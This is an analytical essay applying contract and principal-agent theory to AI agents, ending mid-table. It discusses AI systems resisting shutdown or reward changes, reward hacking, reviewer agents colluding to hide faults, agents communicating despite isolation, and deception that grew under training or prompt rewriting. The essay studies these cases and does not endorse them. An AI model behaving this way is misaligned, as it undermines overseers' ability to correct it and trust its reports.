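Rewards usually stop when training ends, but a deployed system keeps doing what training made likely, even where that would no longer earn a reward. The person who uses the system is also often not the one who trained it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which language models faced conflicting principals in an online shopping task. Stronger adherence to their earlier training could override what the immediate user wanted.

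### Continued deployment as the wage

Owners could instead reward a system by keeping it in use. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can change a system's attitude to risk. In its example, an AI assistant scores 10 when a user is satisfied, 1 when the user is neutral, −20 when the user is dissatisfied and −100 when the user is very dissatisfied. The user ends the conversation if the running total reaches zero, so the assistant cannot lose more than it has. If the total is 10 with one round left, the assistant loses 10 whether the user is dissatisfied or very dissatisfied.

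| Response | Possible results | Average score | Average score that the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one because it ignores most of the possible damage. If many rounds remain, it may become too cautious instead. Suppose it expects to earn a further *V* if the conversation continues past this round. The vague question is worth 1 + *V* and the very detailed answer 9 + 0.95*V*, so it asks the vague question if *V* is more than 160. The designers gave the assistant no attitude to risk. Both departures from the user's interests come from the threat of termination.

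Su uses the same threat to sustain effort. Suppose an AI agent does one job a week and earns a bonus of 1 for each success. Working hard lowers its payoff by 0.5 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while shirking has no such penalty and succeeds half the time. Hard work is worth 0.4 a week on average and shirking 0.5, so the bonus alone isn't enough to make the agent work hard. But if the owner drops the agent after its first failure, an agent that values future payoffs may work hard to keep its job.

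Su's formula implies that the agent will work hard if it values next week at least 0.2 times as much as this week. This threshold seems too low because the formula assumes that shirking always ends the relationship and hard work always preserves it, although hard work also fails 10 per cent of the time in this example. Allowing for this doubles the threshold to 0.4. Su's broader conclusion, that a lasting relationship can partly make up for weak monitoring, still holds.

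The threat works as an incentive only if the system takes its future into account, but dropping systems that fail also selects among systems that ignore their future. If an owner starts with 100 hard workers and 100 shirkers and drops each one after its first failure, about 66 hard workers and 6 shirkers remain after four weeks. Cowen's argument about contracts thus leads back to evolution. For a system that does look ahead, the incentive is dangerous because it also gives the system a reason to resist being switched off. Su acknowledges that any such scheme has to limit this danger.

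### The developer as the agent

A company that sells AI services fits the model better than its software does, because the company wants money, can turn customers away and pays for its own computing. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that economists picture AI agents as motivated by money partly because they conflate the agents with their providers.

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a service that secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens (small pieces of text) to use on a task. The customer sees only the quality of the result and pays the service a fixed share of the result's value. Each additional token improves the result less as accuracy approaches the language model's maximum.

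They fitted this curve to real language models. In one pairing, a small Llama model could reach at most 50 per cent accuracy on a set of maths problems, and a larger one, which they priced at four times as much per token, could reach 82 per cent. The service uses the small model until the service's share reaches about 37 per cent, then switches to the larger one. By their formulas, accuracy jumps at that point from about 47 to 70 per cent. The customer's best contract offers just enough to trigger the switch, so a customer who offered slightly less would get a much worse product. The best contract leaves the customer with value equivalent to about 45 points of accuracy, compared with 37 under the best contract that doesn't trigger the switch.

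Sreenivas and Larson then had a learning algorithm make the service's choices. After 2,000 rounds, it switched models at a share of about 41 per cent, close to the prediction. This supports the theory for a program built to maximise net income, which is a reasonable stand-in for a company. It doesn't show that language models respond to pay, because they only answered the maths problems. When a stronger language model made the service's choices instead, it broadly chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

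Paying for results can therefore discourage a developer from cutting corners on quality. It does less to prevent rare disasters, because companies have limited liability too. Suppose a system earns its developer $1 million a year but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the developer can lose at most its net worth of $500 million, its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so it still gains by releasing the system. A contract with the developer also doesn't settle how the developer will get the system to behave, which is the problem the other two readings were meant to address.

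### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield question the linear contract's assumption that the principal can at least measure what it wants. An ideal contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but people can almost never write one. They fail to foresee some situations, decide that others aren't worth writing terms for, and leave out terms that no court could verify. Designers of reward functions face similar limits. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes are mostly unavoidable, not just the result of careless design.

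Contracts between people have gaps, but they work because other institutions fill those gaps. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. If somebody later puts a vase in the way, the robot will knock it over. A human worker with an equivalent contract will walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it. The worker knows that the employer might fire them or charge them for the damage, that a court would probably side with the employer, and that other people would think badly of them. Many workers would also feel guilty. Lawyers call unwritten conditions, such as not breaking the vase, implied terms.

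Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems must learn to predict what a community would condemn, and weigh that prediction when choosing what to do. They think writing these norms into the reward function would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, for example, breaking the vase may be fine, unless the patients consider it sacred.

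The first of these abilities looks much more attainable now than in 2018, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about right and wrong. The second is harder, because a worker who knows the norms also has a reputation and an income to lose, and an AI system has neither by default. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the law of agency as well as its economics. That law could supply some missing contract terms for the companies and people behind AI systems. Whether the systems themselves give those terms any weight depends on how developers train them.

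Economists also have a remedy for incomplete contracts: give control of the project to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the AI equivalent of selling the firm to the agent would be giving the system people's true utility function, which is the original problem. They suggest approximating that function. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded partly for the network's growth and penalised for bad publicity, which might have discouraged the offensive labels that Google's software once gave to photographs of Black people. This reward would account for more of the consequences, but it would also give the system the company's conflicts with its users.

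People often change contracts as they learn more. A worker may demand compensation for accepting new terms, and a capable AI system might similarly resist a new reward function if it scores well under the old one. The first reward function therefore affects how hard later corrections will be.

### Does a more capable agent make things worse?

In 2019, the economist Robin Hanson used agency theory to challenge a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems become extremely good at pursuing easily measured goals, some of them seek influence, and people gradually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that this would be an enormous agency failure and that he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency to support it. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more is hidden, results are noisier,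 and agents can coordinate more easily, but they have not found that smarter agents make them worse. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents those agents gain are usually modest.

Hanson compared people to a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune. He doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, objected that the argument depends on institutions or rivals that can stop agents from abusing their power. Advisers have sometimes deposed child monarchs, and economists' models of agency rarely include this. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested checking whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult ones. This would be a good test of whether the gap in ability matters, but nobody in the exchange supplied the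 figures.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), concluded that this literature neither supports nor refutes Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them that he expected rents of an ordinary size, and that the danger was that AI systems would accumulate them and later use the resulting influence against people. Agency models can help estimate how large the rents are, but they don't predict what agents do with them afterwards. Easy copying might keep rents low by increasing competition between AI agents, while harder tasks and weaker monitoring would raise them.

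Carlier and Davidson also considered scenarios in which an AI system causes a catastrophe through an action that its principal never thought of. Most agency models rule out this danger by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Carlier and Davidson consulted several contract theorists but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. More recent work has not necessarily filled the gap. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) allows the two parties to have different beliefs about how the world works, but the principal is the one who knows the truth.

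Suppose the principal in the linear contract offers the risk-averse agent a bonus rate of one third, unaware that the agent can inflate measured output by an amount *m* at a cost of *m*²/2. The agent inflates it by one third, and the principal's average profit falls from 1/6 to 1/18. If inflating output costs only a tenth as much, the agent inflates it by 10/3 and the principal's average profit falls to about −0.94. The agent is perfectly rational in both cases. The principal earns less because its model left out an action the agent could take.

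Carlier and Davidson doubted that models with such hidden actions would teach economists much, because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson replied in the comments that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. He seems right, since the example at least identifies a quantity to measure, which is how easily an agent can manipulate the results that determine its pay. But his original argument also assumed that findings about rational agents apply to agents that understand much more than their principals. A perfectly rational agent in these models chooses the best action from a list that both parties know, so the models' modest rents provide little reassurance about an AI system that can find actions missing from the list.

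## What changes with many tasks, many AI agents and many principals?

The contracts so far involved one principal, one agent and one kind of effort. An AI system that handles complaints has to be quick and accurate, may work alongside copies of itself, and serves a customer, a shop and a developer at once. Each complication changes which contract works best, and sometimes the best contract doesn't pay for results at all.

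### Paying for speed when nobody can measure accuracy

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) extended their linear contract to agents with several tasks. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Incentive pay therefore affects how agents divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

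Suppose a shop pays an agent a bonus *b* for each unit of extra speed, *s*, but has no way to measure accuracy. At its normal pace, the agent has an accuracy of 1. Working faster costs it *s*²/2 and lowers its accuracy to 1 − *s*/2, and the agent has no reason to spend more effort restoring it. The agent then chooses *s* = *b*. If a unit of speed is worth 1 to the shop and a unit of accuracy is worth *v*, the best bonus is

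*b* = (1 − *v*/2)/(1 + *rσ*²)

With a single task, the best bonus was 1/(1 + *rσ*²). The numerator is now smaller because each unit of speed destroys accuracy worth *v*/2. For a risk-neutral agent and *v* = 1.5, the results are:

| Bonus | Extra speed | Accuracy | Value to the shop before pay | Agent's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.56 | 0.03 | 1.53 |
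| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

A bonus of 1 would be ideal if only speed mattered, but here it is worse than no bonus. If accuracy is worth more than 2 per unit, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would pay the agent to slow down. An agent that can slow down without effort would exploit this, so the shop should pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure speed perfectly.

The effect is more extreme if the tasks compete for a single budget of attention. Suppose an agent on a fixed wage will spend ten minutes on each complaint and doesn't mind how it divides them between speed and accuracy. The value of its work is the minutes spent on speed multiplied by the minutes spent on accuracy. The shop can ask for five of each and get a value of 25. If the shop adds any bonus for speed, however small, the agent spends all ten minutes on speed and the value falls to zero. An AI agent with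 a fixed token budget is close to this case if its training rewarded only speed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies other than pay. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A developer could train one system intensively to pass software tests and use another system without that training to review the software's design. Employers can also restrict a worker's other activities, and should restrict them most when the worker's main job is hard to measure. By the same reasoning, AI agents whose work is hard to check should have the fewest additional tools and permissions.

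### Sharing the credit

When several agents produce something together, the principal may see only the combined result, and each agent may then put in too little effort. Economists call this free riding. Suppose four agents work on a program. Each chooses an effort *e*, which adds *e* to the program's value at a cost to the agent of *e*²/2, and nobody can tell who added what. If they share the value equally, each receives a quarter of what its own effort adds, so it chooses an effort of 1/4 instead of the ideal 1. The team's surplus, which is the value minus the total cost of effort, is then 7/8 instead of 2.

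Bengt Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no way of dividing the whole output among the agents solves the problem. Roughly, each agent would have to receive the full value added by its last bit of effort, so four agents would need four times as much as there is to share. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) fills in the gaps in the formal proof.

An outside principal can solve the problem by sometimes keeping the output. Suppose it pays each agent 1 if the program's value reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. If the other three agents work fully, the fourth gains 1/2 by working and nothing by shirking. But if the others do nothing, the fourth would have to supply all four units itself, at a cost of 8, so nobody working is also an equilibrium. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that such contracts may fail when agents dislike risk.

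In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers might be able to build AI agents that don't want to shirk. Such agents would have no motive to free ride, but an owner who sees only a team's result still wouldn't know which agents to keep.

### Comparing copies

If the principal can see each agent's output, it can compare the agents. In the earlier linear contract example, the noise in output had a variance of 4 and the best bonus rate was one third. Suppose two agents now handle complaints for the same shop, and events that affect both equally, such as a faulty batch of products, account for 3 of the 4 units of variance. If the shop pays each agent according to the difference between their outputs, the shared noise cancels out and the variance falls to 2. The best bonus rate rises to one half, and the surplus per agent rises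 from one sixth to one quarter.

In Holmstrom's analysis, competition between agents is useful only for the information it provides. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys the later literature using a common model. When agents don't affect each other's work, relative pay is best if their luck is positively correlated, and team pay is best if it is negatively correlated.

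Comparing copies of one AI model should be a good way to judge their effort, because they probably share much of their luck, but it is a poor way to judge their ability. *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2024) gives the example of a manager who hires two people with identical but unknown abilities and tells future employers only the difference between their results. Employers can't learn anything about ability from that difference, so neither person has any reason to work hard to impress them. Copies of one model have identical abilities and identical flaws. If every copy gives bad tax advice, comparing them will not reveal it. An owner deciding whether to keep the model has to compare it with a different model or an outside standard.

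Having copies check one another's work has a similar limitation. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, only 0.1 per cent of faults will get past all three. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5 per cent will get past all three, and adding more copies will barely help. Hadfield and Koh warn that such correlated mistakes could make the economy more fragile as firms adopt the same agents.

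Copies may also make the same choices, whereas the standard models assume that each agent decides separately. If two copies always choose the same effort, the difference between their outputs doesn't depend on that effort, so relative pay gives them no reason to work. If the four agents in the programming team always choose the same effort, sharing output no longer causes free riding, because each receives *e* − *e*²/2, which is highest at the ideal effort of 1. Both results hold even if the copies never communicate. How far they apply to real copies depends on how similar the copies' instructions and situations are.

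### Collusion

Relative pay also encourages agents to collude. Two agents competing for a prize of 2 can agree to put in little effort and split the prize. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that the principal may benefit from cooperation if agents can observe each other's effort, because team pay gives them a reason to keep each other working. If agents can't observe effort but can share their bonuses, their side deals only make the principal's problem harder.

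In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole analysed collusion between an agent and its supervisor. Suppose an AI reviewer finds a fault in a coding agent's work, and reporting it would lower the agent's score by 10 points. The agent would give up to 10 points to keep the reviewer quiet. If half the value of any secret favour is lost in the transfer, the reviewer gains at most 5, so a reward slightly above 5 for each reported fault is enough to prevent collusion. The easier it is to trade favours, the larger this reward has to be. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent and cares as much about the agent's score as about its own reward, it will hide the fault without any favour unless the reward exceeds 10. The principal must also be able to verify the faults, or the reward will encourage the reviewer to invent them.

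*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents who work in sequence, share information that the principal lacks, and can collude. Because these agents have limited liability, how they divide the gains among themselves matters to the principal and affects how the principal should delegate.

Trying to separate the agents may not solve the problem, because they may still communicate. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A principal whose contract depends on separation should therefore test whether the agents are separate.

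Competing firms could also collude through a shared supplier of AI agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company might sell agents that are good at keeping prices high when they interact, which they call "backdoor collusion". The firms that buy these agents would not have to discuss prices, or even know why their profits had risen.

### Serving several principals

An AI assistant on a shop's website has at least three principals: the developer that trained it, the shop that wrote its instructions, and the user who asks it questions. Economists call this common agency, and Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston developed its theory in the 1980s. Suppose a user asks about replacing a broken kettle, and the assistant can give one of three answers.

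| Answer | Value to user | Value to shop | Value to developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to repair it | 10 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| Recommend a suitable kettle | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Recommend an expensive kettle | −3 | 8 | −1 | 4 |

An assistant that maximises its total reward recommends the suitable kettle if each principal's reward to it rises and falls with that principal's gain. It recommends the expensive kettle if only the shop's rewards count. It can also recommend the expensive kettle when all the rewards count, if the user wrongly thinks that kettle is as good a choice as the suitable one. The user then rewards that recommendation with 7 instead of −3, which raises its total reward to 14.

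Real principals also have different kinds of influence. Developers shape a system before anyone else uses it, shops can change its instructions, and most users can only rate it or leave. Checking the system is again a public good, so each principal may leave it to the others.

It is also unclear who should be legally responsible for what an AI agent does. Hadfield and Koh consider registering each agent to a person or company that is accountable for all its actions, but note that few legal systems hold people liable for what they couldn't foresee or prevent. An alternative is to give AI agents legal personhood and assets that courts could seize. This would partly address the problem of agents that cannot pay for losses, but only if the threat of losing assets affects how the agents behave.

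### When buyers cannot see quality

A buyer has to choose an AI system before writing a contract. George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of used cars, that hidden quality can ruin a market. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who stop selling.

Suppose a good AI system costs its maker $6 per job and is worth $10 to the buyer, while a bad one costs $2 and is worth $3. Buyers cannot tell them apart, and competition between buyers drives the price up to the average value. If half of the systems are good, the price is $6.50, so good systems earn their makers 50 cents per job and bad ones earn $4.50. If makers reinvest their profits, selection on profit gradually increases the market share of bad systems and lowers the price. Once fewer than about 43 per cent of the systems are good, the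 price is below $6, so the makers of good systems leave the market and the price suddenly drops to $3.

A guarantee can help. Suppose good systems fail on 10 per cent of jobs and bad ones on 80 per cent, and makers can offer to pay $10 for each failure. The guarantee costs the maker of a good system $1 per job on average and the maker of a bad one $8. At a price of $8 per job, only makers of good systems can profitably offer the guarantee. But guarantees only work for failures that buyers notice and can prove.

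Records of past behaviour are another possible solution, since buyers can avoid systems that have cheated. Hadfield and Koh caution that more records are not always better. A permanent blacklist might exclude a good system over one accident, long records can concentrate business on a few well-established agents, and AI agents might erase or falsify their histories. Records also have to identify the underlying system, because buyers cannot learn from its past failures if a developer can relaunch the same weights under a new name.

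### Renewal rules select even when nothing wants renewal

As the example of hard workers and shirkers showed, an owner who drops systems that fail is also selecting among them, even if the systems want nothing. Which systems spread depends on what the owner checks.

Suppose a chain of shops uses two types of AI system. Careful systems close 60 per cent of complaints on time and resolve 90 per cent of them. Hasty systems close 90 per cent on time but resolve only half. Each quarter, the chain checks one complaint per system, keeps the systems that closed theirs on time, and replaces the rest with copies of those it kept. Hasty systems survive 1.5 times as often, so they grow from 10 per cent of the population to a majority in six quarters. An agent that wanted money could have become similarly hasty if the chain had paid a bonus for speed.

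The chain could also check whether each system resolved its complaint, and drop any system that did not. If it still requires speed, it has to check at least 77 per cent of the complaints for careful systems to have the advantage (assuming that speed and resolution are independent within each type). If it ignores speed, careful systems have the advantage with any amount of checking. Ignoring speed is the counterpart of Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. When accuracy is hard to check, it can be better not to select for speed. The amount of checking still affects how fast the population improves. If half the systems are hasty, checking every complaint reduces their share to 10 per cent in about a year, while checking one in ten takes about 13 years.

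Selection, like training, works without the system accepting any terms, but it requires variation and heredity. If every system is a copy of one model with the same instructions, the chain keeps the lucky ones and replaces the rest with identical copies. If the chain buys replacements from a supplier whose stock is always half careful and half hasty, the share of careful systems levels off at about 83 per cent, even when the chain ignores speed and checks every complaint. If the chain keeps or drops whole teams, a useless agent stays as long as its teammates do well.

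A hasty system that anticipates the rule might take care only with complaints it expects the chain to check. Selection would then favour systems that are good at predicting which complaints the chain will check.

Owners might also compete through the preferences they give their agents. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people choose their AI agents' preferences and the agents then bargain on their behalf. Suppose pairs of agents divide $10. Two flexible agents split it equally, a tough agent gets $7 when paired with a flexible one, and two tough agents fail to agree and get nothing. If owners copy the more successful type, then under the replicator equation the share of tough agents settles at 40 per cent. At that point 16 per cent of bargains fail, and the average agent earns $4.20 instead of the $5 it would earn if all agents were flexible. People could make an AI agent almost as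 stubborn as they liked, whereas they have limited control over a human negotiator's character.

### Selection among rules

Firms also copy one another's rules, such as how to supervise agents and what to punish. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) models this in two steps. First, agents settle into an equilibrium under each rule. Then the rules that produce better results for firms spread according to the replicator equation.

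The main example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. If both players cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the partner serves three. A firm can add a penalty for defecting that grows with each earlier defection. Once the penalty exceeds one year, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. If each earlier defection adds 0.4 years, the penalty passes one year after the third defection.

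A rule's fitness depends on the average results of people and AI agents under it and on how these results vary together, and running the rule lowers its fitness. If we ignore the joint variation and the weights on people and AI agents add up to 1, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is worth one year per agent. Penalties therefore spread if monitoring and enforcement lower fitness by less than that. A strategy such as tit-for-tat, in which agents cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move, could win by achieving the same cooperation without central enforcement.

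The model is useful because it connects incentives inside a firm to selection between firms, but it has not been fitted to data. Harré illustrates the argument with case studies, including an Amazon scheduling algorithm that gave workers less than eight hours between shifts. Harré reports that Amazon eventually abandoned the algorithm and treats this as selection against a bad rule, but one case doesn't show that bad rules usually disappear.

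A more serious limitation is that a rule's fitness depends only on results inside the firm and the cost of the rule. A rule that helped a firm's agents collude against its customers could therefore spread as easily as one that stopped them from shirking.

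## What do experiments and usage data show?

Most of the growth rates and payoffs in the models so far are assumptions. In a few experiments, researchers have made AI agents compete and recorded which behaviour becomes common. Large datasets also track which AI models people download and modify. The experiments are good evidence that competition can change the behaviour of AI systems quickly, and sometimes for the worse. The usage data are harder to interpret because many things change at once.

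### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market that is the clearest case of selection on a population. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents had a tool for submitting answers but no calculator.

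Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent that got its first three answers wrong went bankrupt. In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost 1. An agent that wrote 309 tokens every round, the average at the start, went bankrupt in its fifth round. To replace a bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation on its prompt. The agents never learned the payment rule or their results, and they had no memory, so they could not plan for the market.

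A third, neutral condition had no payments. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. This measures the effect of rewriting without selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
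| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they suggest that Claude tends to rewrite prompts in ways that encourage longer and more accurate answers. This effect would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Comparing each market with the neutral condition is therefore safer than comparing it with its own starting point. Relative to the neutral condition, charging for tokens lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points (27 relative to the starting point), and fining wrong answers raised it by 27 (57 relative to the starting point). The comparison with the neutral condition may understate the effect of the fines, because the accuracy condition replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so involved much less rewriting.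 Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection, all except the longer answers in the accuracy condition, which did not differ significantly in length from those in the neutral one.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token condition even though accuracy itself had no price. Token use and accuracy are correlated traits because the model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it.

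In 1983, Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed biologists how to measure selection on correlated traits. In the simplest case, selection acts on only one of two traits. If it lowers that trait's average by one standard deviation, the other trait's average falls by 0.82 standard deviations, which is the correlation between the two traits here. The next generation inherits the whole change only if copying preserves both traits.

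The market kept prompts with instructions like "Do not write a single word" and removed those that encouraged careful work. The result resembles the multitask problem in contracts, where paying for speed makes an agent neglect accuracy, though no agent in this market shifted its effort from accuracy to speed.

Such correlations also depend on the technology. An agent with a calculator could answer briefly and correctly, so a charge per token might do little harm. Other correlations may be less obvious to market designers. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave much more widely, which few people would have predicted.

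### Lost lineages

Each run started with twenty founding prompts. On average, 6.7 of them still had descendants at the end of a run in the neutral condition, 5.1 in the accuracy condition and 1.3 in the token condition. In eight of the ten token runs, every surviving agent descended from the same founding prompt.

Lineages can disappear by chance, without selection. With two random replacements per round, chance alone would leave about six of the twenty lineages after 25 rounds, close to the neutral result. The token condition had almost the same turnover but lost many more lineages, which points to selection. In the accuracy condition, turnover was so low that chance alone would have left about ten lineages, but only half that many survived.

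The largest lineage made up 93 per cent of the final population in the token condition, compared with 32 per cent in the neutral one. A hidden flaw in the winning founder's prompt could therefore have reached nearly every agent if it survived the rewriting.

### What the arithmetic market leaves out

Pilgrim and colleagues used one language model and one kind of task. After a pilot, they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Their agents did not trade or communicate. Because one market fines mistakes and the other charges for tokens, comparing them does not isolate the effect of either rule.

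The token market had probably not settled by the end, either. The average agent earned 100 and spent 160 in the last round, so bankruptcies would have continued. More importantly, the market had no customers who could refuse to pay for wrong answers. The experiment shows that selection can ruin a trait that nobody pays for, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in real markets. The danger seems greatest where buyers pay for computing power but rarely check the work.

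### Cooperation passed between generations

An earlier experiment found that the same selection rule can have opposite effects on different language models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had populations of twelve agents play the Donor Game. In each round, agents met in pairs, and the donor in each pair chose how much of its resources to give up. The other agent received twice that amount. All agents get richer if they all give generously, but each does better in the short run by keeping what it has.

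Agents never met the same partner twice, so they could not return favours directly. A donor could see what its partner had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on, going back up to three rounds. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each language model.

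Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly with GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even Claude developed cooperation in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. This is plausible, but even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two runs with the lowest initial giving were the two that failed to develop cooperation.

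In another version, donors could also give up some of their resources to destroy twice as much of their partner's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up richer on average than without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14.29 per cent and ended up much poorer.

The experiment applies selection to a population by removing poor agents and keeping rich ones. But it also involves reasoning, because the agents knew the rules and that only the best half would survive. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Some or all of the trend could therefore come from how each model revises advice. A neutral condition like the one in the arithmetic market would help separate this effect from selection. All three models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a reason not to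 assume that findings about one model's populations apply to another's.

### When one system learns to win

Competition can also change a single system through learning. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty people, simulated by the language model GPT-4o mini using short personal profiles, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

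The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Kind of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
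| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases and less common in the other. The abstract combines results less carefully. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with the simpler method, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise comes from text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

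The gain in persuasiveness seems real, since people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. It is less clear that falsehoods caused the gain. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent while its sales hardly changed, so some of the rise in misrepresentation may be a side effect of training. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches instead of winning ones would test this, much as the neutral condition did for rewritten prompts.

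In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents that bid for contracts revise their own instructions. Two agents describe their services to a client, played by GPT-4o, which sees only what they write. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs at least 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants. After a five-round session, one bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its instructions, while its opponent does not.

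When the models had no instructions about deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 8 to 44 per cent, and its share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 52 to 68 per cent. Both measures also rose for the other four models.

Ying and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as the spontaneous emergence of deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Deception increased but did not emerge, because the agents already told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before any bidder revised its instructions. Testing stability would require adding a few honest newcomers to a population of deceptive bidders, but in this experiment only one bidder revised its instructions, and only once. The client also never found out whether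 the winner could do the job, so lying could not damage a bidder's reputation.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Before the rewrite, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the client's instructions to name a winner. Agents instructed to be more honest also did well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest with such instructions. But these agents still included falsehoods in about 40 per cent of their turns, so their success is weak evidence that honesty helps agents win.

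The four experiments therefore study different processes.

| Experiment | What changes | What follows a loss | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts in a population of 20 | A copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaces a bankrupt one | Selection on a population |
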